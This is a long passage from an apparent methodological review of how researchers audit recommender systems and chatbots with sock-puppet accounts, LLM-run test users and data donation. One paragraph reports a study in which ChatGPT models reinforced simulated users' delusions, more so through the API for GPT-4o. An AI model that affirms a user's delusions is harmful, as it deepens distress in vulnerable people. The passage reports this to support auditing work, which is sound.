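The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of posts per account and ρ is the correlation between posts from the same account. Suppose ten accounts with the same persona collect 500 posts each, which is about how many videos the bots in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* watched in a day. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.1 = 50.9. The 5,000 posts then carry as much information as 5,000 / 50.9, or about 98, independent posts.

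Treating correlated posts as independent can make noise look like personalisation. Suppose an audit collects 5,000 posts and 30% of them are political. An auditor who treats every post as independent will report a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points, when the correct margin is about 9. A five-point gap between two personas would then look conclusive, but it could easily be noise.

More posts barely help, but more accounts do:

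| Accounts | Posts per account | Total posts | Equivalent independent posts (ρ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 98 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 100 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 459 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 847 |

Ten accounts can never provide more than 10/ρ independent posts, which is 100 here, however long they run. An auditor also needs several accounts per persona to estimate ρ. With only one, the auditor can't distinguish the effect of the persona from the peculiarities of the account. The formula also assumes that the accounts are independent of each other, which may not be true if they all connect through the same proxy.

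Hannák and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which assumes that search results are independent, and got p-values below 0.0001 at each position on the page. Their 200 Google users ran 80 searches each, or 16,000 in total. If the correlation within each person's searches were 0.1, these would give about as much information as 1,800 independent searches. An average gap of 11.7 points would still be far too large to be chance in a sample of that size, so the main finding probably stands even though the p-values are too small.

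### The amplification ratio

Overlap scores show how far two feeds differ, but not which content gains. The amplification ratio compares how often people see something in a ranked feed with how often they see it in a chronological feed, which lists posts from followed accounts in order of time. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) defined it for two groups of Twitter users, a treatment group with the ranked feed and a control group with the chronological one:

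amplification ratio = (share of treatment group reached / share of control group reached − 1) × 100%

If a party's tweets reach 3% of users with the ranked feed and 2% of those with the chronological feed, the ratio is 50%, because reach is 50% higher with the ranked feed. A ratio of 0% means that both groups are equally likely to see the tweets. The measurement depends on the split between users, which would be noise for an outside auditor.

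Reach counts each user once, so the ratio for a group can differ from the ratios of its members. Suppose two politicians each reach 10% of users in both feeds, but they reach the same users in the chronological feed and entirely different users in the ranked feed. Each politician's ratio is 0%, but their combined reach is 10% in the chronological feed and 20% in the ranked feed, a ratio of 100%.

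Outside auditors seldom have access to such groups. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) adapted the ratio for sock puppets on X (formerly Twitter), using politically balanced accounts as the baseline instead of a chronological feed. For each author, the study took the average number of appearances per 1,000 tweets in the timelines of left-leaning puppets and of balanced ones, added one to both, divided the first by the second and subtracted one. Averages of 5 and 2 would give 6/3 − 1, or 100%. Adding one to the averages avoids division by zero and keeps rarely seen authors from getting enormous scores. This version measures only personalisation, so an author whom X promoted equally to everyone would score 0%.

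*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) measures an author's amplification by subtracting the number of their tweets in users' chronological timelines from the number in their ranked timelines, rather than dividing one by the other. This choice affects which authors appear most amplified. An author who goes from 100 appearances to 150 gains 50 tweets, or 50%, while one who goes from 1 to 4 gains 3 tweets, or 300%. The chronological baseline also favours accounts that post often. News outlets were much more dominant in the study's chronological timelines than in its ranked ones, so an outlet can appear to lose from ranking partly because of how often it posts.

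## How the auditor's choices change the result

Audits of the same platform often contradict each other. Some researchers have found that YouTube steers people towards extreme videos, and others that it steers them towards popular, mainstream ones. YouTube may have changed between the studies, but the researchers also made different choices, such as whether the accounts were logged in, how much of each video they watched and which video they started from. A few studies have tested how much these choices matter.

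### One setting at a time on YouTube

*How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, 2024) compared groups of sock puppets that differed in a single setting. Each puppet first watched 32 training videos. The researchers made two training sets on the same topics, such as the flat earth. The niche set came from fringe Reddit forums and averaged 25,000 views per video, while the mainstream set came from YouTube searches and averaged 5.9 million. After training, each puppet opened a "seed" video on an unrelated topic and followed YouTube's recommendations from there.

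Each video came with at least 40 recommendations, each of which led to at least 40 more, so the possible paths form a tree far too large to explore in full. The researchers followed five paths, each ten videos deep. One always took the top recommendation, another the bottom, and three took positions in between. Every video a puppet watches can change what it sees next, so each path needed its own identically trained puppet. The researchers collected at least four trees per setting, 96 in all, and kept the trees they were comparing synchronised to within a few seconds.

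They measured the effect of a setting by subtracting the difference between trees within groups from the difference between trees across groups. The table shows the effects on the average number of views of the recommended videos. An effect is not statistically significant if its 95% interval includes zero.

| What the researchers changed | Effect (millions of views) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
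| Training set, with the mainstream seed | 0.84 | 0.34 to 1.33 |
| Training set, with the niche seed | 1.82 | 1.46 to 2.19 |
| Seed, after mainstream training | 1.51 | 0.73 to 2.31 |
| Seed, after niche training | 2.87 | 2.68 to 3.05 |
| Logging in or only keeping cookies | 0.05 | −0.90 to 0.99 |
| Watching 100% or 50% of each video | −0.29 | −0.86 to 0.28 |
| Watching 50% or 25% | −1.03 | −3.52 to 1.53 |
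| Watching 25% or 10% | −0.85 | −2.10 to 0.43 |
| Clicking a link or loading its address | 0.02 | −0.59 to 0.64 |
| Clearing the watch history or keeping it | 2.65 | 1.82 to 3.46 |

Changing the single seed video generally had a larger effect than changing all 32 training videos. Chandio and colleagues see this as a recency bias, in which the last video watched can outweigh a long history. Recommendations also changed along each path, averaging 13.7 million views directly after the seed but 6.0 million ten videos deeper, where they came from a narrower range of channels. Auditors who stopped at different depths could therefore describe YouTube very differently.

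However, the comparison between seed and training set is not quite fair, because the two training sets covered the same topics, while the researchers deliberately chose seeds that differed in both topic and popularity. They also used only one seed of each kind, so some of the effect could be specific to those two videos. The study gives good evidence that the latest video matters a lot, but weaker evidence that it matters more than the training.

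Logging in, watching more of each video and clicking on links made no significant difference to the popularity, channel diversity or topics of the recommendations. This is convenient for auditors because each logged-in account cost the researchers $8 a month, and watching long videos to the end can take thousands of hours of computer time.

But with only four trees per setting, the tests could have missed large effects. The interval for logging in extends to 0.99 million views, and changing the training set had an effect of 0.84 million with the mainstream seed, so logging in could matter as much as the training set did there. For watching half or a quarter of each video, the interval extends to 1.53 million, about the same as the effect of changing the seed after mainstream training. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the researchers calculated the intervals from pairs of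 trees, and pairs that share a tree are not independent. They also ran these tests only with the mainstream training set and seed, so an auditor of fringe content can't assume that the same shortcuts are safe.

The result on watch time may not apply to short videos either. Chandio and colleagues suspect that YouTube counts a view after about 30 seconds, which is less than 10% of many of the videos their puppets watched.

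They also suggest that auditors could reuse an account after clearing its watch history, since clearing it changed the recommendations. But they compared cleared accounts with uncleared ones and did not check whether a cleared account behaves like a new one.

### A simulated platform with a known ranking rule

Outsiders who get a surprising result from auditing a real platform can't look up the right answer, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024), in *Auditing the audits*, simulated a platform similar to Twitter and wrote its ranking rule themselves. They trained a model to predict likes and retweets from 16.7 million tweet views that volunteers had shared through a browser add-on. They took 6,363 real French accounts and collected tweets from many of the people those accounts followed. For each simulated session, they produced one chronological feed and another ranked by the predicted chance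 of a like or retweet.

Sock puppets often follow too few accounts. In one earlier Twitter audit they followed fewer than 60, whereas three quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150 and a third follow more than a thousand. In a simulation with realistic numbers of followed accounts, the median tweet was 47 minutes old in the chronological feed and 4.5 hours old in the ranked one. For users who followed only 10 to 100 accounts, the medians were 2.8 and 4.8 hours. An auditor with puppets like these would report that ranking makes tweets less than twice as old, although it makes them almost six times as old for a realistic population. Most of the error comes from the chronological baseline, because a user who follows few people has to go further back in time to fill a feed.

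Following few accounts also affects the measured variety of authors, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti are inconsistent about the direction of the effect. In one place they write that it exaggerates the difference between the two feeds, but their correlation indicates the opposite. So does their discussion, where they explain that a ranking system can change a feed more when it has more tweets to choose from.

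Short sessions exaggerate the effect of ranking. The volunteers' median session was 30 tweets. When the simulation recorded only the top ten tweets, ranking appeared to reduce the variety of authors by 40%, compared with 30% for realistic sessions. The 2020 Twitter audit that copied real users' follow lists recorded 50 tweets, more than in about 73% of real sessions. In the simulation, recording 50 tweets made the effect of ranking look slightly smaller than it was.

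An audit can also measure a difference correctly but explain it wrongly. Across all simulated users, the ranked feed showed tweets by far-right members of the French parliament 70% more often than the chronological feed did. The ranking rule used only predicted engagement, though an auditor might conclude from this average that it favoured the far right. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti split the users by their politics, they found that ranking mostly gave people more tweets from politicians close to their own views.

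The choice of measure could reverse a result. Far-left users got 34% more tweets from members of the far-left party LFI in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, but 10% fewer far-left users saw at least one such tweet. An auditor who counted tweets would conclude that ranking amplified the party, while one who used the reach-based amplification ratio would conclude the opposite.

The simulated feeds contained only tweets from followed accounts and did not adapt to what users did. The errors could therefore be larger or smaller on a real platform.

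### Repeating TikTok audits

Mosnar and colleagues tried to repeat two TikTok audits, published by Boeker and Urman in 2022 and by Vombatkere and colleagues in 2024. The work took five months, or about nine person-months. The published code for the first audit lacked essential parts, such as the description of its database, and the link to the code for the second no longer worked. The papers left out details such as how long the accounts watched some videos, and in places a paper and its code disagreed. The team also could not recalculate the original results, because they had no list of the videos TikTok had recommended.

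Some of the original design was out of date. The 2022 audit had included accounts interested in a sports event held that year, and TikTok was unlikely to recommend videos about it years later. TikTok had also changed. About one item in four was now an advertisement and one in 20 was a livestream, and the code of its web pages changed several times during the project. The team also corrected an apparent design error in some of the earlier tests, in which accounts had watched a smaller share of the videos they were meant to like than of the others.

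In January and February 2025, the team ran 17 tests covering location, watch time, likes and follows, with one test of identical accounts to measure noise. Each test compared a control account with a second account. Both were due to watch 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart.

The feeds of identical accounts were only about 10% similar, compared with 35% in the 2022 audit. Mosnar and colleagues conclude that TikTok's recommendations have become much more diverse. But they measured similarity by comparing the hashtags of every video in one feed with those of every video in the other and taking the average, not by counting the videos the feeds shared. Even the videos within one account's feed were only about 20% similar by this measure, so two identical feeds would score far below 100%. The team's location tests also included control accounts that behaved identically in the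 same country, and it reports similarities of 25% to 38% between them. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the drop from 35% is real.

Depending on the measure, an auditor comparing locations could also describe the same feeds as almost entirely different or as mostly alike. Under the strict hashtag measure, the similarity between most foreign accounts and the US control accounts was roughly a tenth of the similarity among the control accounts. The team then tried a looser measure, in which two videos matched if they shared any hashtag or if one hashtag contained another, as "cutecat" contains "cat". Under this measure, the control accounts were 80% to 90% similar to each other and about 65% similar to most of the foreign accounts.

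The earlier audits had found that following creators changed a feed more than watching or liking videos. In the repeat, watching had the strongest effect, but only by some measures. One measure was how much the popularity of recommended videos fell over time, on the theory that a personalised feed moves towards niche content. Popularity fell by 2% for accounts that watched random videos for longer and by 38% for their control accounts, so watching seemed to have made the feed less personalised. But when Mosnar and colleagues compared hashtags, the accounts that watched for longer became about two percentage points less similar to their controls, while accounts that liked or followed did not move away from theirs. The team relied on the hashtag result, although the two-point change is small and most of the tests had only one pair of accounts.

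The length of an audit can also change which user action appears to have more effect. Accounts that liked videos on their assigned interests at first saw fewer such videos than accounts that only watched them for longer, but later saw more. Watch time also mattered more than it had on YouTube. Playing a video four times had a strong effect, whereas the earlier TikTok audits had found little gain from watching more than 75% of a video.

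Records supplied by TikTok suggest that its website did not register likes and follows from either bots or ordinary users, which may be another reason they had little effect. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* points out that the 2022 audit also mainly used the website. If follows did have the strongest effect in that audit, the website may have handled them differently then.

Bans left further gaps. TikTok banned accounts in Italy so quickly that the team could not run the audit there. It also banned five accounts towards the end of the study and 15 more afterwards. It flagged the German account as suspicious before the account had finished its four sessions. The German account's feed was unusually similar to those of the US accounts, possibly because it had been shown fewer videos.

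### Findings that did not last

An audit can make its own findings out of date. In July 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported on a TikTok sock puppet that watched sad or depressing videos twice and all others once. After 36 minutes and 224 videos, 93% of the videos TikTok showed it were about depression. In November 2021, Aarne repeated the test as closely as possible (*Auditing TikTok's Recommender System with Sock Puppets*, 2022). TikTok showed the new puppet only two videos about depression in almost six hours, the first after about 700 videos.

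Aarne concludes that TikTok had probably changed its recommender in response to the newspaper's report. The timing fits, because TikTok made an announcement the next month about avoiding clusters of similar videos and gave sadness as an example. But the two tests also differed. TikTok required a US phone number to open an account, so Aarne ran the puppet without an account, in a single session through a commercial relay in Atlanta. Aarne also used only one puppet, and notes that A/B tests may give different puppets different versions of the recommender.

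Aarne's other puppets, most of them in Finland, saw little or no personalisation either, whether their assigned interest was politics, school or frisbee golf. Aarne believes that TikTok had reduced personalisation in general. But TikTok may not have detected the puppets' interests, since they all used very similar browsers and watched for hours at a time. Later audits produced strongly personalised feeds, so any general reduction did not last.

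Findings about politics on TikTok have also conflicted. Earlier audits, including one from the 2024 US presidential election, found that TikTok pushed accounts towards right-leaning videos. In January 2026, Pecher and colleagues trained four accounts equally on videos for and against right-wing politics. The accounts kept engaging with both sides, but videos against right-wing politics made up about 85% of the political videos TikTok showed them at the start and 90% at the end, according to the fitted trend. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States at the time may partly explain this. With four accounts and one short period, they can't separate a change in the algorithm from a change in what people were posting.

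### Repeated audits and the AI-Auditology project

Mosnar and colleagues call for longitudinal audits, which researchers repeat over time, and for published code and data. If researchers repeat an audit only once, several years later, they can't tell whether a different result comes from changes in the algorithm, the available videos or the method. Regular repeats with the same instructions would keep the method constant. If the results then shifted suddenly after a platform announced a change, the algorithm would be a more likely cause than a gradual change in content. Published lists of recommended videos would help researchers check this.

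The AI-Auditology project, which the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT) in Bratislava ran from August 2024 to June 2026, tried to make such repeats cheaper. The project produced the audits by Mosnar and colleagues and by Pecher and colleagues, as well as *The DSA's Blind Spot*. Its concept paper, *Model-based Algorithmic Auditing of Social Media AI Algorithms*, proposed using a simplified model of a platform's users, content and interactions to help researchers design and run audits.

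In this approach, an auditor first writes a platform-independent scenario that specifies the simulated users, what they do in each phase and what to measure. The auditor and the software then turn the scenario into instructions for a particular site. If TikTok moves its "like" button, programmers have to repair the code that presses it, but the scenario stays the same.

The model of users is meant to give the accounts a realistic mix of ages, locations and habits. According to KInIT's *AI Auditology D.1.2 Final report* (2026), TikTok did not provide the data the team wanted for this model. The team applied and appealed several times but got only limited access to a restricted computing environment, so it used surveys, scientific papers and marketing statistics instead. These sources describe platforms' users in aggregate, so they may miss how habits combine in real people.

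KInIT's *D4.1 Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026) reports that the software supported TikTok and YouTube Shorts by 30 June 2026, and describes the project's methods as "first prototypes". A person still had to help create the accounts, because platforms may ask for phone verification or set puzzles that are hard for software to solve. Both audits that KInIT uses to demonstrate the system examined TikTok.

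KInIT published the code for analysing the results of both audits and offers the data for research. Another team could check the calculations, which was impossible with the older TikTok audits. Collecting comparable new data would be harder, because both audits used the commercial language model GPT-4.1 to classify which videos matched an account's interests, and a different model might classify them differently.

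KInIT does not report repeating either audit at a later date. Pecher and colleagues collected data in September 2025 and January 2026, but the second group of accounts had different training, so the second round was not a repeat of the first. They leave longitudinal audits across several platforms to future work.

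## Test accounts run by language models

A scripted persona often differs in two ways from the account it is compared with. Suppose one account has a 1960 birth date and follows Republican politicians, while another has a 2000 birth date and follows Democrats. If the first sees more toxic posts, the cause may be the birth date, the follows or both.

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) separate the two by having a language model play the user. A fixed prompt describes a person, and the model chooses that person's reaction to every post. The researchers can then change what the platform knows about the account while leaving the prompt alone. They want to estimate:

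E[Y | signal s₁, policy π] − E[Y | signal s₀, policy π]

Y is an outcome, such as the share of toxic posts in a feed, and E[Y] is its expected value. A signal is something the platform can see or infer, such as a declared age of 25 (s₀) or 55 (s₁). The policy π, here the model and its prompt, is the rule that turns each post into an action. The formula gives the average change in the feed when the same user declares a different age. The two accounts in the first example differ in both signal and policy, so comparing them gives E[Y | s₁, π₁] − E[Y | s₀, π₀], which mixes the two effects.

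Hannák and colleagues had already separated behaviour from signals for gender on Google, and *The DSA's Blind Spot* had done so for age on TikTok, so Morosini and colleagues are too sweeping when they write that existing audits fail to do this. In the TikTok study, a language model only judged whether a video matched the account's interest, and a script did the rest. If the model also chooses the action, the test account can react to posts that the researchers did not anticipate.

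Accounts run under the same fixed policy can still behave differently. If X shows angrier posts to the "older" account, the model reacts to those posts, and X may respond to the reactions. The formula includes all of this in the effect of the declared age.

### The experiment on X

The accounts ran from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. The researchers drew the ages, homes and education of 14 personas mainly from census data. They based the personas' politics on a Pew Research Center typology that sorts Americans into nine groups, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives" and "Progressive Left".

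Each persona was meant to have 80 accounts, in four groups of 20. One group was the baseline, and each of the others changed one signal: the birth date entered at registration, the gender suggested by the display name, or the state suggested by the internet address. Sign-up failures left about 15 accounts per group, and the median account was active for 12 days. For one persona, the baseline group and the location group were both placed in California. The proxies set only the state, so X probably couldn't detect the change, and the location group was in effect a second baseline.

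GPT-4o first chose which of X's suggested accounts each test account would follow. Each test account then had eight ten-minute sessions a day, half on the algorithmic For You feed and half on the chronological Following feed. GPT-4o received one post at a time and could like it, follow its author, open the replies or ignore it.

The prompt told GPT-4o to do one of the first three at least once every five posts, although it had no memory of earlier posts and so couldn't keep count. It acted far more often than that, opening the replies on 57% of posts and liking 6%, but it followed an author only 13 times in 243,259 decisions. Few people are likely to open the replies to more than half the posts they see. However, the overall engagement rate was 63% to 64% in all four groups, so it is unlikely to explain differences between them.

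### What the For You feed added

The researchers used a version of the amplification ratio that compares the average share of posts in each feed. The table shows how much larger or smaller each share was in the For You feed.

| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Change, all accounts | Change, left-leaning accounts | Change, right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
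| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

\* The 95% interval includes zero.

These are relative changes. Right-leaning posts rose from 14.9% of the feed to about 18.4%, and toxic posts rose from 3.9% to about 5.4%.

Right-leaning posts increased about equally for left-leaning and right-leaning accounts, so X was not simply matching posts to users' views. Toxic posts increased only for left-leaning accounts. This difference in toxic posts is limited evidence about left-leaning and right-leaning users in general, because it is based on eight left-leaning and six right-leaning personas, and half of each side came from a single Pew group.

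The For You feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the table shows the effect of switching feeds, not of ranking alone. The baseline depends on which accounts GPT-4o followed at the start. If it had followed angrier accounts, the Following feed would have been more toxic and the For You feed would have seemed milder by comparison.

Much of the difference between the feeds already existed on each account's first day, when toxic posts were up 37.9% and right-leaning posts 29.8%. X had little data on the accounts' behaviour by then, so the overall increases probably have more to do with what X shows new accounts with these follow lists than with GPT-4o's unusual behaviour. X may treat established users differently. The first-day figures combine all accounts, so they don't show whether the left–right gap in toxic posts existed from the start.

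### Age, gender and location

The researchers measured each signal's effect by subtracting the Following share from the For You share for each account and day. An effect that changed both feeds equally would not show up in this measure.

Averaged over all personas, the signals made little difference. Of 18 estimates, two were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one. The share of toxic content was 0.8 percentage points higher for accounts with an older declared age, and the share of polarising content was 1.6 points lower for accounts in more urban states. Neither result remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

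The researchers then estimated the effects separately for each persona. The 14 personas, three signals and six outcomes gave 252 estimates, of which 26 were significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance. For each outcome, a joint test rejected the hypothesis that no signal affected any persona. Morosini and colleagues conclude that X responds to the same signal differently for different users, and that these effects cancel out in the average. They call this analysis exploratory.

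The 26 significant results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the estimates are not independent. All three signals are compared with the same baseline group, so a few unusual accounts in that group can shift all three estimates. The outcomes also overlap, since every right-leaning post is also a political one. False positives would therefore tend to cluster, which makes a total of 26 more likely to arise by chance. The joint tests allow for the shared baseline, but their standard errors can be too small with only about 15 accounts per group. A permutation test that shuffled the four group labels within each persona would be a useful check.

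### When the model's biases cancel

GPT-4o may react to posts differently from the people it imitates. Morosini and colleagues correctly argue that any additive bias cancels when they compare accounts with the same persona, but the bias may not be additive.

Suppose 10% of the posts X shows a real user would be toxic at a declared age of 25, and 14% at 55. If GPT-4o's behaviour adds three points in both cases, the audit measures 13% and 17%, and the four-point gap is correct. But if GPT-4o keeps opening the replies to toxic posts and X responds by showing half as many again, the audit measures 15% and 21%, a gap of six points. If GPT-4o instead ignored toxic posts that a person would have opened, the gap could be too small.

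The second kind of bias is more plausible on a feed that learns from its user, because the model's actions depend on what the platform shows it. The researchers assigned the signals at random, so the experiment can still show whether X responds to a signal, but not how large the response would be for a human user.

Comparisons between left-leaning and right-leaning accounts lack even this protection, because the accounts have different prompts. If GPT-4o makes left-leaning personas more likely to read arguments, that could explain some of the gap in toxic posts.

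### How closely models resemble people

Direct comparisons between models and people give mixed results. *MOSAIC* (2025) built a model-run agent to match each of 204 people and showed both groups the same posts. The numbers of likes and comments did not differ significantly, though people shared slightly more than agents did. But averages can match even when an agent likes entirely different posts from the person it represents. *LLMs are Introvert* (2025) compared simulated discussions with real ones. Agents reproduced people's stances better than their emotions, and over time their range of attitudes became narrower than in the real data.

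In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) ran 13,835 agents on simulated Twitter feeds of 40 posts. Adding two news posts at random positions raised engagement with news from 0.03 to 0.23 actions per feed. Putting the two posts at or near the top raised it to 1.62. An earlier study of people had found that adding news had an effect in the same direction and of similar size relative to the amount added. The researchers had no such comparison for the much larger effect of position. The model read all 40 posts at once, so it may simply have given more weight to the start of a long text. The X experiment avoids this problem because GPT-4o was given one post at a time.

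An agent's persona may also have little influence on what it does. Li, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, tried to predict which forums agents would join next on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. The agents' self-descriptions did not improve the predictions, and recommending the most popular forums worked better than some methods that learn individual tastes. Moltbook's agents do not have to state any preferences, whereas GPT-4o received a detailed persona with every post on X. The Moltbook result is a reason to check that a persona affects an agent's choices, but it does not show that personas never do.

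### Test accounts on chatbots

Chatbots such as ChatGPT can also adapt to their users by storing facts about them or drawing on past conversations. Many audits simulate this without an account. They send questions through an API, an interface for software, and place an invented profile or an old conversation before each question.

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, compared simulated users with 800 real ones, half on ChatGPT and half on Gemini. The real users pasted 13 set prompts into their own logged-in accounts. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time through the API without user history, but 35% in real users' sessions. Simulations that added old conversations produced less variety than real users saw, while those that added invented profiles tended to produce the most, sometimes more than real users saw.

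Personalisation may not explain the whole difference, because the real users also used a different interface. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from new accounts with memory and chat history switched off. On average, the chatbots were 3.4 percentage points less accurate on the website than through the API. An audit of personalisation therefore needs a control account on the same website with memory and chat history switched off.

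### Giving a chatbot account a history

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tried to give new ChatGPT accounts political views through the memory feature. They repeated four short statements, such as "I support DEI programs" (diversity, equity and inclusion), up to ten times, but ChatGPT stored nothing. When they then discussed the topics with it, ChatGPT stored the Democratic persona's support for abortion rights after eight messages, and the persona's views on DEI and gun control at the first mention after that.

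The Republican persona was harder to create. ChatGPT responded with counterarguments and had not stored the persona's opposition to DEI after 20 messages or its concern about vaccination after ten. The researchers finally told ChatGPT to remember both. The two accounts therefore differed in how they had acquired their memories as well as in their politics. Morosini and colleagues set out to solve the same problem on X.

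Direct commands are also unusual in ordinary use. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that about 95% happened automatically. A more realistic test account would build up its memories through ordinary conversation, and the auditor would check what ChatGPT had stored before testing it.

*The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested 15 models with detailed profiles of invented users, including a full professor at Stanford and an adjunct at a regional university. The researchers found that the complexity of these profiles made it hard to isolate the effect of any one demographic trait. Changing a single line of an otherwise identical profile would avoid this problem.

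### When every reply is new

Auditors can check whether the same video appears in two feeds, but two chatbot replies longer than a few words are rarely identical. Auditors therefore compare the replies' wording, the items recommended, or features that graders identify.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu measured the Jaccard similarity of the words in their accounts' answers to eight questions. The Republican and Democratic accounts with memories scored 0.24 on average. Two versions of the Republican persona, one using memory and the other written instructions, scored 0.23, so by this measure their answers were no more alike than those of opposing personas. The researchers asked six of the questions only once and set up no identical accounts, so they couldn't estimate how much the answers varied by chance. They also suspected that ChatGPT had introduced a new answer format to some accounts before others,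 which could have changed the wording for reasons unrelated to politics.

The content of some answers gives better evidence of personalisation. When the personas with written instructions asked how to improve the world, the Republican one got advice about securing borders, while the Democratic one got advice about climate change and human rights.

Random variation can look like personalisation when an auditor asks each question only once. Suppose a chatbot recommends Tesla in 60% of its replies, regardless of who asks. If two accounts each ask once, there is a 48% chance that only one of them will be recommended a Tesla (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If each asks 100 times, the percentages of replies recommending Tesla will usually be within about 14 points of each other, so a larger gap would suggest a real difference between the accounts.

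When a chatbot's memory is off, an auditor can repeat a question in new chats without training the account, which is difficult on a feed. If memory is on, the questions may change what the chatbot stores. The auditor still needs several accounts per persona, as on a feed.

Long conversations vary even more, because each reply affects the next message. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had the language model Kimi K2 play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. It held 56 conversations of 20 turns with two ChatGPT models, half through the API and half on the website, where research assistants copied the messages by hand. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, through the API as on the website. GPT-5 showed more on the website, but the difference was smaller. The researchers used temporary chats, so they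 did not test what happens when ChatGPT remembers a troubled user's earlier conversations.

The simulated user was not always believable. In one conversation, it reported being in an ambulance and then in hospital while continuing to chat. Instructions can also make simulated users unrealistic. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), the prompt for a depressed user also told the model that its goal was to test whether the chatbot reinforced negative beliefs. A model given that goal may push harder than a person looking for help.

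The chatbot can also change between audits. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results from October 2025 with those of an earlier project that used the same 14 opening messages in August. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, such as challenging the user or suggesting outside help. By October, helpful behaviour was far more common than harmful. GPT-4o's results were about the same in both months, so a change in the test procedure is unlikely to explain the difference. An auditor who tested one persona in August and another in October could have mistaken this change for personalisation.

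## Data donation from the records platforms hold

Platforms keep records of what their users watch, search for and like, and people in the European Union can demand a copy of their own records. In data donation, a user requests this copy and gives some of it to researchers. The copy usually arrives as a compressed folder of files called a data download package. A package can go back months or years, so researchers can study an election campaign after it has ended, whereas test accounts have to be running during the campaign.

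### The right to a copy

The legal basis for data donation is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15, the right of access, entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company processes about them. The company must also explain why it uses the data, how long it keeps them and who else receives them. Article 20, the right to data portability, lets people move their data from one service to another.

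*How to Drill Into Silos* (Leschke, Pöhn and Pallas, 2024) compares the GDPR's right of access (Article 15) with its right to data portability (Article 20). Under Article 20, a company has to supply the data a user provided in a form that software can read. Article 15 also covers data the company has observed or derived, such as a user's inferred interests, but the company may supply these in a less convenient form. Auditors therefore tend to want the data covered by Article 15 in the format required by Article 20. Many download pages don't distinguish between the two rights.

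The company normally has a month to respond and can't charge for the copy. Some companies leave the file online for only a few days, so a participant who forgets to download it has to request it again. Researchers can't make the request themselves, because the right belongs to the user. Platforms often provide the same files outside the EU, and several of the studies below used American donors.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can also request non-public data directly from the largest platforms. Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026), in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data*, see these requests and data donation as complementary. Data from the platform suit questions about whole populations, while donation lets researchers combine each participant's records from several platforms with that person's survey answers.

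### From request to upload

Port is an open-source tool for running data donation studies. *Privacy preserving local analysis of digital trace data* (Boeschoten, Mendrik and colleagues, 2021) presents the first version, and *Port* (Boeschoten, de Schipper and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that researchers can adapt to any platform whose files have a predictable format.

Researchers first recruit participants, often through a survey company. *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms* (Wedel and Ohme, 2026) used a German online panel. At the end of a survey, 2,318 people who used Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube could choose which platforms' data to donate. They received €5 for the first platform and €3 for each additional one.

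The participant then requests the file, following the researchers' instructions. It can arrive immediately or take up to a couple of weeks, and researchers lose participants because of the wait. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, 1,149 people submitted their YouTube history but only 466 submitted TikTok data, although the payment was $5 for each. TikTok took several days to prepare its files, so participants had to come back and upload them in a separate survey.

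Once the file is ready, the participant opens Port in a browser and selects the file. Port runs a script that the researchers have written for that platform and that question. The script runs in the browser on the participant's own device, extracts only the data the study needs, and can also summarise them. In a demonstration with Google location data, it replaced addresses with labels such as "Place 1" and added up the time spent at each. With a WhatsApp group chat, participants can pick out their own name and the script then gives everyone else an anonymous label, which matters because the others have not consented.

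Port shows participants the extracted data in a table, where they can delete rows before clicking "Yes, donate" or "No". Researchers receive nothing unless the participant clicks "Yes, donate". An identification code can link the donation to the participant's survey answers, so researchers can compare, for example, the videos people saw with the party they planned to vote for.

Port shows researchers that a participant deleted rows, but not which ones, so a researcher measuring exposure to extreme videos can't tell whether a donor removed those videos. It is also nearly impossible for heavy users to review the table properly. *The Challenges of Working with TikTok Data Donations* (Bruns, 2026) reports on a talk by Felicia Loecherbach about a study of about 100 Dutch adolescents. Some of their files listed hundreds of thousands of videos. TikTok supplied only a link and a time for each video,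 so the adolescents could not easily see what they were sharing.

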